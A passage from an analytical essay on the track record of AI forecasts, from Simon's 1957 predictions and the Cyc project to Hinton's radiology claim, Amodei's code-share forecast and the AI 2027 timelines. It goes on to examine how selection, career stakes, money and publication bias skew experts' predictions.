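| Machines cannot originate mathematics (Lovelace, 1843, and successors) | Mathematics and others | Failed in 2026 | Reasoning models, scale, proof checkers | None offered |
| Models fail at simple pictures and consistency (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) | AI evaluation | Still stands, but shrinking | Nothing yet | None offered |

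Critics were good at spotting obstacles but bad at naming the remedy. Six rows include a proposed remedy, and none of the six clearly worked. That is a small sample, since even if one such remedy in five worked, six in a row would lack a clear success about a quarter of the time (0.8<sup>6</sup> = 26 percent). The table also gives little support to the view that scaling alone is enough, because in most rows a new method came before the scale that made it useful.

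The larger problem is that these are famous cases, not a random sample. Nearly all of them involve people who criticised a method that later won or backed one that lost. Jelinek also said that his field needed a new idea, as did Rumelhart and Hinton. They meant the ideas they were working on, and they were right. Adding those two cases changes the count of remedies that worked from none of six to two of eight. Histories also include experts who wrongly said computers would never do something, but leave out critics who were right about a minor method. To get a fair sample, someone would need to take, say, every paper from one 1995 conference that called for a new approach and look up what happened. Optimistic forecasts have failed too, and a list of those alone would mislead in the opposite direction.

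The rows also aren't independent. Reasoning training helped overcome the obstacles that Marcus, Chollet and the sceptics about mathematics had described, all within about two years, so these three cases are weaker evidence about the breakthrough view than three separate tests would be. Comparing how quickly models beat the ARC tests with the 17 years that Minsky and Papert's obstacle stood doesn't measure acceleration, because each new ARC version went only a little beyond what models could already do.

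Finally, the famous list leaves out obstacles that have persisted with little attention. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and 37 years of research have produced only partial remedies. Written notes and long contexts let models work around the problem for many tasks, but new ideas and scale have made less progress on it than on any other obstacle critics have named.

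## Earlier claims that existing methods were enough

Optimists have been making forecasts with specific dates for about as long as critics have been naming obstacles. The forecasters in this section believed that researchers already had the right method and only needed to extend it. Herbert Simon thought the method was search guided by rules of thumb, Douglas Lenat thought it was hand-written knowledge, and the more recent forecasters thought it was neural networks.

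### Simon's forecasts of 1957 and 1965

Simon, an economist who helped found AI, had a working program to support his forecasts. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from a theorem to statements that would imply it. It used rules of thumb to choose which statements to try, because there were far too many possible proofs to try them all.

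Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years in a November 1957 speech, which he and Newell published in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

| Simon's forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
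| A computer will write music that critics value | Some critics have admired such music, but nobody can say when the forecast came true |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This has not happened |

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Machines could not do this by 1985 and still cannot.

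Simon badly underestimated how much computation chess would need. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four for each player, means considering about 2.3 trillion lines of play. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program for an IBM computer considered only seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four moves ahead. That left about 2,400 final positions, which took the machine eight minutes, or about five a second. Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Simon expected well-chosen rules of thumb to make up for slow machines, but the search that eventually succeeded was close to exhaustive and ran on hardware tens of millions of times faster. Dreyfus, Simon's best-known critic, was also wrong about chess, because he underestimated how well computers would play.

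### Expert systems and Cyc

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, concluded that knowledge mattered more than general reasoning. If so, engineers could improve a program simply by adding rules. The best commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers ordered machines as long lists of parts, and XCON checked that the parts would work together, using rules such as "if the order has a disk drive but no controller, add a controller". The company estimated that XCON saved it about $25 million a year.

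XCON also shows why adding rules stopped being worth the effort. It started in 1980 with about 750 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987. Engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as the products changed, or about 12 every working day, and each change could interfere with other rules. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck urged the United States to match a ten-year Japanese government programme to build machines that would reason over large stores of knowledge. The programme ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

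Lenat thought expert systems failed because they had too little knowledge of the ordinary world. In his example, a medical program given a description of a rusty car diagnoses measles. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down common sense in a logical language. Its staff entered facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that dead people stay dead. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected Cyc to know enough by then to learn the rest by reading.

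Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project, says it grew to about 30 million rules and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That was 120 times as many rules and nearly six times as much labour as Lenat had estimated, but Cyc never started learning by itself. Its owners sold it for narrow business uses.

Cyc is the clearest case of scaling the wrong thing. Its staff added about 15,000 rules per person-year, and skilled labor does not get cheaper the way computation does. GPT-3 picked up much of the common sense that Lenat wanted by learning from about 300 billion tokens of text that people had already written for other reasons. Supporters of the breakthrough view can reasonably ask whether LLMs are another Cyc. One difference is that Lenat had nothing like a scaling law. Developers of LLMs have plotted model size against measures of ability across many orders of magnitude,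 but nobody could do this for Cyc to see whether the project was on course.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to Quartz (2023), he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Many later accounts omit the ten-year estimate.

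The ten years have passed, and the profession is doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* (2026) cites a forecast that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26 percent over three decades. The technical half of the prediction has proved more accurate. By early 2026, about three quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that American regulators had authorised were for radiology. Some only draft reports or flag urgent scans, but others read particular kinds of image at least as well as a trained radiologist.

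In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons for the error. The first is that hospitals do more scans when reading them costs less. If software halves the time it takes to read a scan but the number of scans doubles, a hospital needs as many radiologists as before. The second is that he had based his picture of the job on one former student, who "didn't particularly like people" and only read scans, whereas most radiologists do other work too.

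In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on matters outside it. Someone who took the advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid career because of a forecast that was partly right.

### Amodei on who writes the code

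Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that a year on it might be writing "essentially all" of it. The caption on a Fortune article by Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, presented this possibility as a firm prediction.

Six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to assess the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. The following month Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the forecast even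 on the charitable reading that it covered only Anthropic. It put Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's shared code base at about 50 percent. Counting scripts that someone runs once and throws away would bring the figure closer to 90 percent.

In 2026 the dispute shifted from whether AI would write 90 percent of code to when. The programming blogger John Gruber had expected to laugh at the forecast on its first anniversary, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he concluded that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new lines by then. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), still called the prediction "clearly wrong", largely because Amodei had overestimated how fast people would adopt the tools. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code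 in September* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after the forecast, though the share may have passed 90 percent earlier. Redwood Research had expected the whole process to take 9 to 15 months.

Amodei's missed prediction should count only modestly against him. Redwood Research read him as giving it about a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months, which left 35 percent for what actually happened. A sceptic who had put the chance of failure at 75 percent gave the actual outcome about twice the probability Amodei did. Amodei was still closer than anyone who expected AI to remain a minor tool for programmers. Redwood Research was more troubled that he seemed unwilling to admit the miss, since his company gains if people believe that AI is progressing fast.

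The percentage is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90 percent, but the engineer is ten times as productive only if the added lines are worth as much as the engineer's own. Redwood Research guessed that a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reported in the same filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. METR's researchers studied the company that autumn and estimated that its AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate.

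### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that they later said depicted the most likely year for AGI. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and automated research then sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The AI researchers also invent new methods, including a replacement for written chains of thought, so the scenario is not a pure scaling forecast. But like the scaling view, it assumes that scaling up present methods will be enough to produce the automated researcher.

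Many news reports in early 2026 said that the team had pushed its forecast back from 2027 to the 2030s. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, compared the scenario's date of 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s for autonomous coding. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that such comparisons mix two statistics, the most likely year and the median, which is the date by which the probability reaches 50 percent. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives each of the next three years 10 percent, and spreads the rest over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2030.

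Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, and his colleague Eli Lifland had given median dates before, and those did change. The dates below are for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group reconstructed some of the early ones from remarks about related milestones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
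|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates reflect the shift of about a year and a half described in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had found that AI agents' coding abilities were improving faster than it expected.

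In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and found that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. The scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, as had its estimate that the best Chinese models would trail by about six months. But China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, though it does in the scenario, and surveys did not show the predicted rise in public concern.

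The forecast moved again three months later, after METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. A speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model. All the contributors now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of expert-level AI across all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

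Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites different data showing that the length of real tasks AI could reliably finish inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied.

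In January 2026 a reader could have concluded that *AI 2027*, like Simon's forecasts, had set its date too early. By November its writers thought 2027 had been about right. The scenario's main claims will remain untested until the end of next year.

### Forecasts that held or were too cautious

Amodei's best claim to foresight is "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017 and described to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In it he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and two factors that keep the calculation numerically stable. This was an unusual view two years before Sutton's essay and well before Kaplan's scaling laws, and the next nine years largely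 confirmed it.

But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, which is imprecise in places. He says GPT-1 had just come out, but OpenAI published it in June 2018. The list is also broad enough to be hard to refute. He counts predicting text, learning from human ratings and solving checkable problems all as objectives that scale, so the move to reasoning models fits the hypothesis even though others call it a change of method.

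Forecasters who extended a measured trend have generally done better than those who guessed a date. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the rising ratings of chess programs and predicted that one would beat the best human by 2000, which happened in 1997. Simon had predicted the same event without a trend to extend, and missed by 30 years. OpenAI fitted a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve closely predicted GPT-4's loss on a body of computer code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also says that some abilities remain hard to predict this way.

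Several forecasts proved too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI's scores on standard tests a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their median forecast was 12.7 percent, but the best model scored 50.3 percent. Lifland, who had also underestimated this progress, responded by moving his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI could finish had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The recent rate, tenfold a year, is about three times that.

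Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI found that forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 had been too high, though it thought the error was too small to give most forecasters reason to change their views. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to make higher forecasts.

### A study of 95 dated predictions

We cannot tell from stories about famous forecasters how often forecasts fail. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). In a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single median year. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, whether made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions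 looked just like those of non-experts, and like the older predictions that had already failed.

The widely cited comparison with non-experts rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column describing how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed it was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, the groups did differ. Researchers who worked specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside both AI and futurism expected it later.

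The other finding holds up, with limits. The study used predictions that somebody had noticed and collected, so striking ones are probably over-represented. Forecasters also meant different things by human-level AI, and many of the dates they gave had not yet arrived in 2012. The study is evidence that people have been bad at predicting when AGI will arrive, but it does not favour either view of how, because it did not separate forecasters who expected existing methods to succeed from those who expected a new idea.

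### How these forecasts go wrong

| Claim | Author's field | Outcome | What was missing | Did the author's method get there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion and new theorem by 1967 (Simon, 1957) | Symbolic AI | About 30 years late | Computer speed | Partly: exhaustive search won at chess |
| Any human work by 1985 (Simon, 1965) | Symbolic AI | Failed | Learning from data, among other things | No |
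| Common sense from 250,000 rules (Lenat, 1986) | Symbolic AI | Failed, even with 30 million | Learning from text | No |
| AI better than radiologists within five to ten years (Hinton, 2016) | Neural networks | Partly right about scans, wrong about jobs | Knowledge of the profession | Yes, for some scans |
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei, 2025) | Head of an LLM company | Late; true at Anthropic by September 2026 | Time | Yes |
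| AGI most likely in 2027 (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) | AI forecasting | Open | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Compute and data matter most (Amodei, 2017) | Neural networks | Largely held | New training methods helped | Yes |

The most serious mistake is to scale the wrong method. Cyc needed a different method, and more money and more rules would not have saved it. When a method is wrong, a forecast that it will be enough fails in the way the breakthrough view predicts. Simon's 1965 forecast failed this way too, since no amount of hand-written search enabled machines to see or understand speech.

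Hinton mistakenly equated a capability with its use. Software can read scans well without replacing radiologists, and it can write a large share of the lines of code without doing the same share of the work. Such a forecast can fail even when the technology does exactly what its inventor expected, so the failure is no evidence that AI needs a new idea. It supports the economic skeptics' argument instead.

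In the remaining cases, the forecasters were right about the direction but expected the result too soon. Simon expected a computer chess champion within 10 years, and it took 40. Amodei expected his prediction to come true in three to six months, and it took somewhere between 9 and 18. The waits were roughly two to four times as long as forecast, but these are well-known misses, so multiplying every optimist's date by three would be a mistake. Progress came sooner than Kurzweil predicted for chess, and sooner than Steinhardt's forecasters expected.

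Scoring the two sides the same way also favours optimists who give no date. Critics who say that a method will never do something can be proved wrong at any time, but no missed deadline can disprove the claim that existing methods will get there eventually. Simon, Hinton and Amodei gave dates, and Lenat said how many rules would be needed, so anyone could see that their predictions were wrong.

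## How a researcher's field, career and employer can shape a forecast

Simon, Lenat and Hinton each bet on the method they worked on, and most of the famous critics recommended a remedy from their own field. Self-interest could explain this, but forecasters can also honestly favour their own work, sometimes because they know more than other people. A reader who knows of a forecaster's commitments still has to work out how they could have affected the forecast, and in which direction.

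### Optimists choose the field

People who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* models how this biases expert forecasts. In its model, a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and a view of how technology has developed in the past. Because optimists are keener to enter the field, experts as a group lean towards early dates for reasons unrelated to their expertise. The same selection happens again when AI researchers decide whether to specialise in AGI.

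An invented example shows how this works. Suppose half of 1,000 students expect AGI in 20 years and the other half in 60, for an average of 40. If 30 percent of the optimists and 10 percent of the others become AI researchers, the field has 150 optimists and 50 others. Its average forecast is then 30 years, although nobody has learned anything about AI yet. Among the 800 who stay out, the average rises to 42.5 years. If 40 percent of the field's optimists and 10 percent of its other members then specialise in AGI, the specialists' average is about 23 years.

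The shift in the field accounts for ten of the 12.5 years between its forecasts and everyone else's, because the field is the smaller group. AI Impacts argues that most of the bias among real forecasters lies with the researchers for the same reason. Later learning may not remove this bias. If everything the students learn moves their forecasts by the same amount, the gap stays the same. It closes only if they replace their hunches with a procedure that other people can check, but AI Impacts found that most forecasts of human-level AI still relied on personal judgement.

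To estimate the size of the selection bias, AI Impacts compared forecasts by occupation in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several decades between AI researchers and people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, since wishful thinking and similar biases probably widen them too.

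That ceiling is not firm, because expertise also affects forecasts and nobody knows in which direction. If people learn from working on AGI that it is harder than it looks, and add ten years to their forecasts, selection must have taken off 30 years to leave a gap of 20. If they instead see real progress that outsiders miss, selection might account for none of the gap. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers, which favours selection as the explanation because most futurists don't build AI systems. But the collection has only 41 statements made since 2000, six of them from futurists, and all 41 predate today's LLMs.

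AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements, and 80 percent of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted them. Selection would distort the overall picture less if every group made forecasts in proportion to its size.

People also choose employers whose methods they believe in. An engineer convinced that scale is enough will apply to a company with the chips, and one who doubts it will probably go elsewhere. When a company's staff agree that scaling works, their agreement may reflect who applied for the jobs. The best check is to ask people who know as much but entered the field for another reason, such as engineers who went into speech recognition before AGI was widely debated.

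### Obstacles seen from close up

Researchers know the problems in their own specialty best. Someone who works on continual learning has watched many ideas fail there, but has seen the rest of AI mainly through finished papers and demonstrations.

Suppose a milestone needs five abilities, and each is the specialty of one researcher. Each researcher gives a 30 percent chance that someone will solve their own problem within ten years, and a 90 percent chance for each of the other four. If the five outcomes are independent, every researcher arrives at 0.3 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 20 percent, but names a different bottleneck. All five could agree on this forecast and be badly wrong, because the true chance is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, about a quarter of one percent, if they are right about their own problems, and 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, if they are right about one another's.

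What researchers have been exposed to may explain why critics such as Chomsky and Pearl described real obstacles in their own fields but misjudged which methods would overcome them. Knowing how the usual methods fail on a problem doesn't tell a researcher which other method will work.

Closeness to a technology can also affect how sure people are of it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had earlier studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argued that uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from the making of a technology. The makers are fairly uncertain, because they remember the awkward tests and the judgement calls behind the official accuracy figure. Committed users are the least uncertain, such as officials whose programme depends on the missile but who don't do the measuring. Uncertainty rises again among people who distrust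 the whole enterprise or back a rival, such as supporters of bomber aircraft.

If AI follows this curve, the firmest believers in scaling should be executives, investors and companies that build products on LLMs. The engineers who train the models should be less sure, because they know about ideas that worked in small trials and failed in large ones. But MacKenzie offered the curve as a sketch, not a plot of measurements. Engineers who have watched many models match their predicted loss may also have better grounds for confidence than missile designers, who could never test their weapons in a real war.

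Makers can also be too attached to their work to see its faults. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She found that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying the shortcomings of their own models. She also had trouble separating makers from users, because people at several sites build parts of the same model. Makers and users are hard to separate in AI too, since one team may pre-train an LLM that another team refines and a third turns into a product.

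Researchers whose forecasts are shaped by the problems they encounter in their work usually describe one obstacle in detail and dismiss the others in a phrase. The detailed account is worth believing, but a reader needs other specialists to assess the remaining obstacles.

### Skills that a new approach would devalue

A researcher who has spent 20 years on one method has skills, software and a reputation that lose value if another method replaces it. The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth rarely persuades its opponents, and instead triumphs because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

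Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested Planck's idea on Darwin's theory of evolution, and the blog Nintil summarises their results. Ten years after Darwin published the theory, 50 of the 67 scientists in their sample had accepted it. Those who had accepted it had an average age of 39.6, and the rest averaged 48.1. This gap supports Planck only weakly, because ages varied so much within each group that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Among the scientists who accepted the theory, the older ones did so about as quickly as the younger ones.

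The link between age and support for a new idea varies across studies of other theories. Nintil describes a chapter of the *Handbook of Genius* that pools data on 28 scientific controversies between 1543 and the 1960s, involving almost 4,000 scientists. Those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea. The correlation between age and support ranged from −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, which younger people favoured, to +0.09 for the 19th-century case against spontaneous generation, the idea that life can arise from non-living matter. Older geologists were the first to support plate tectonics, possibly because backing a controversial theory early is less risky for a professor with a secure post.

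In everyday research, younger scientists are somewhat more likely to try new ideas. For *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2015), Packalen and Bhattacharya searched the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 for new ideas and checked who built on them. According to Nintil, the rate of building on new ideas was 22 percent for researchers at the start of their careers and 15 percent for those 40 years in. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually heads the laboratory, tried new ideas most often.

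Age is a poor guide to what a researcher would lose by switching methods, so it is better to look at each researcher's situation. Even a professor who can't be fired has students whose prospects depend on the laboratory's methods.

A leading scientist can also affect a field without resisting anything. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 3,076 narrow biomedical subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent scientists who were still active. It compared each subfield with others built around a similar paper from the same journal and year, whose senior author was about the same age and still alive. This accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If papers fell by 10 percent after a death and by 15 percent in the comparison subfields, the death would have raised output by about 6 percent relative to what was likely without it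 (0.90 / 0.85 = 1.06).

| Papers in the subfield after the death | Change relative to the comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter | −3%, which could be chance |

Within five years of a scientist's death, the extra papers from non-collaborators made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and they drew on different literature. Fewer than one in 100 of the dead scientists had sat on a grant review panel, so probably few had blocked outsiders by denying them funding. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had hesitated to challenge them. Fewer newcomers arrived where the scientist's former collaborators controlled access to funding or journals.

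When a field has no rival to its main method, respect for its leaders may be part of the reason. LeCun describes something similar in AI, a decade in which researchers avoided neural networks. However, Nintil's reviewer finds the increase in the most-cited papers suspiciously large, and the newcomers mostly added to existing knowledge without overturning it. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics with its huge collaborations. The largest AI laboratories, where one training run may need thousands of chips, are more like particle physics collaborations than like a group studying yeast.

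One sign that career interest is shaping a forecast is that the forecaster dismisses a rival method in general terms without having used it. Another is that they interpret every new success, whoever achieved it, as support for the method they already knew.

### Money and the employer

A forecast can also bring in money. Venture funds usually have to repay their investors after about ten years, so a founder who says the product is 25 years away will not get funding, however good the reasoning. The founders the public hears from have therefore mostly promised something sooner, even if none of them exaggerated. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute needs to show investors that the spending will pay off. Staff who doubt that it will have a reason to keep quiet, so outsiders may hear the company's view from many people without hearing any of the doubts.

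Financial interest doesn't always make the people who sell a technology the most optimistic about it. Nuclear power is an example from outside AI. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which 67 American and European experts gave 393 estimates of the cost of building a reactor in 2030, covering different reactor types and levels of public research funding. The paper compared the experts by employer, allowing for reactor type, funding and country. Public-sector experts expected costs about 15 percent higher than academics did, and industry experts about 37 percent higher (14 and 32 percent by a logarithmic approximation).

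Industry experts were the least optimistic about the cost of new reactors, even though they might profit from them. Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest this is because industry experts think more about labour, materials, licences and permits, which academics tend to overlook. They also suggest that American experts gave estimates about 22 percent below those of Europeans because the Europeans had recently seen new plants run over budget.

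Exposure seems to have outweighed money here, although a high estimate can also serve an industry that wants subsidies. The pattern doesn't hold for every technology. Type of employer made no difference to the central estimates of 65 experts on the future cost of solar panels. Among 169 experts on five energy technologies, those in private companies were generally more confident than those in academia or the public sector. That would fit MacKenzie's curve if most of the company experts were committed users, but the comparison didn't group them that way.

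An AI company's staff may also know things that outsiders don't, so their optimism isn't necessarily a sales pitch. Results from unreleased models could make them more optimistic, and failed training runs could make them less so.

Money's influence on a forecast is easier to detect when the forecast changes with the audience. An executive risks little by exaggerating on stage, but a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks lawsuits. Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes came from a securities filing, so it deserves more trust than Amodei's remark to Benioff. A forecast that goes against the employer's interest deserves even more trust.

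### Which forecasts reach the public

Some distortion comes from which opinions get published rather than from how people form them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published than late ones. People who expect human-level AI within a decade find it more worrying than people who expect it in a century, so they write more about it, and publishers are probably more interested in their books. People also tend to state opinions they think others don't share, although this should favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

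A collection of forecasts can also be skewed because some people never state theirs. In an example from AI Impacts, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the other five have no reason to. Someone who collects predictions from these books will find five, with a median around 2025, although the median for all ten writers is 2050.

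People who compile forecasts can leave out skeptical opinions even when they are on record. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala used listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. It also contained several estimates of exactly 70 years, apparently because somebody had asked a group whether human-level AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded the first answer as a date and ignored the other two.

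AI Impacts tried to measure the total effect by comparing public statements with surveys. People generally agree to take a survey before they know each question, and they can answer easily and anonymously, so those with striking opinions are less likely to be over-represented. The median forecast in public statements was earlier than the median in surveys, by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. The comparison misses any distortion that also affects surveys, such as the effect of who chooses to become an AI researcher.

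Publicity can also favour later dates. When early forecasts are common, a postponement is news, as in the headlines about *AI 2027* in early 2026. In either case, readers can check the original wording, since later accounts of Hinton's and Amodei's forecasts left out the qualifications.

### When the belief came first

In all these mechanisms except selection, the forecaster's situation affects the forecast. Often the forecast comes first and the forecaster chooses a job to match it. LeCun described the kind of system he thought AI needed in a 2022 paper, more than three years before he left Meta and founded a company to build it, so the company cannot have caused that view. During those years he criticised LLMs, although Meta's heavy spending on them gave him a reason to keep quiet. If Amodei's recollection is right, his belief in compute also dates from four years before he co-founded Anthropic.

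Dated records are the most useful evidence on this question. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, but the largest change in his median forecast date, about 41 years, had come by 2021, so working there can't explain it. He may still have had other commitments, because during that earlier period he worked for organisations that study the risks of AI.

A commitment such as founding a company can sustain a belief that it did not create. LeCun now has more to lose by concluding that LLMs are enough. Judging a founder's forecast therefore requires looking at both what they believed before the commitment and how their views change afterwards. If a founder updates more slowly on surprising results than people who once held the same view but have no company, the company is probably part of the reason.

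Founders may be unrepresentative even if they formed their beliefs honestly, before starting their companies. Suppose 100 equally able and unbiased researchers estimate when a method will succeed, and their estimates scatter around the right date with a standard deviation of ten years. On average, the earliest estimate will be about 25 years too early. The person who made it has the strongest reason to start a company, and will probably be the one who appears in the newspapers.

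The clearest evidence would come from commitments that people acquire for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Azoulay and colleagues used deaths because scientists don't normally choose when they die. In AI, an equivalent might be a company buying a laboratory and moving its staff onto LLMs. Suppose the staff's median date for AGI was 2040 before the purchase and 2034 two years later, while the median for similar researchers elsewhere moved from 2040 to 2038. Developments that affected both groups would account for two of the six years, and the new employer for the other four. If both groups had moved by the same amount, there would be no sign that the employer mattered.

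### Commitments on every side

Almost everyone who makes forecasts about AI has something to gain or lose, including the people who criticise AI companies for having an interest.

| Forecaster | What is at stake | Direction of the likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a company that sells LLMs | Investment and customers | Existing methods are enough, and the milestone is near |
| Founder of a company that builds an alternative | Investment | AI needs a new method, and that method is near |
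| University researcher with little compute | Grants and the value of existing skills | Ideas matter more than compute |
| Long-standing public critic | Reputation and audience | Scaling will fall short |
| AI safety researcher | Funding and influence | Powerful AI is near and dangerous |

University researchers have a reason to hope that ideas matter more than compute, because they have little compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, for example, used about a hundred-millionth of the compute of the largest training runs. Researchers who can run only small experiments will also rarely see effects that appear only at large scale, which further inclines them to think that ideas matter more.

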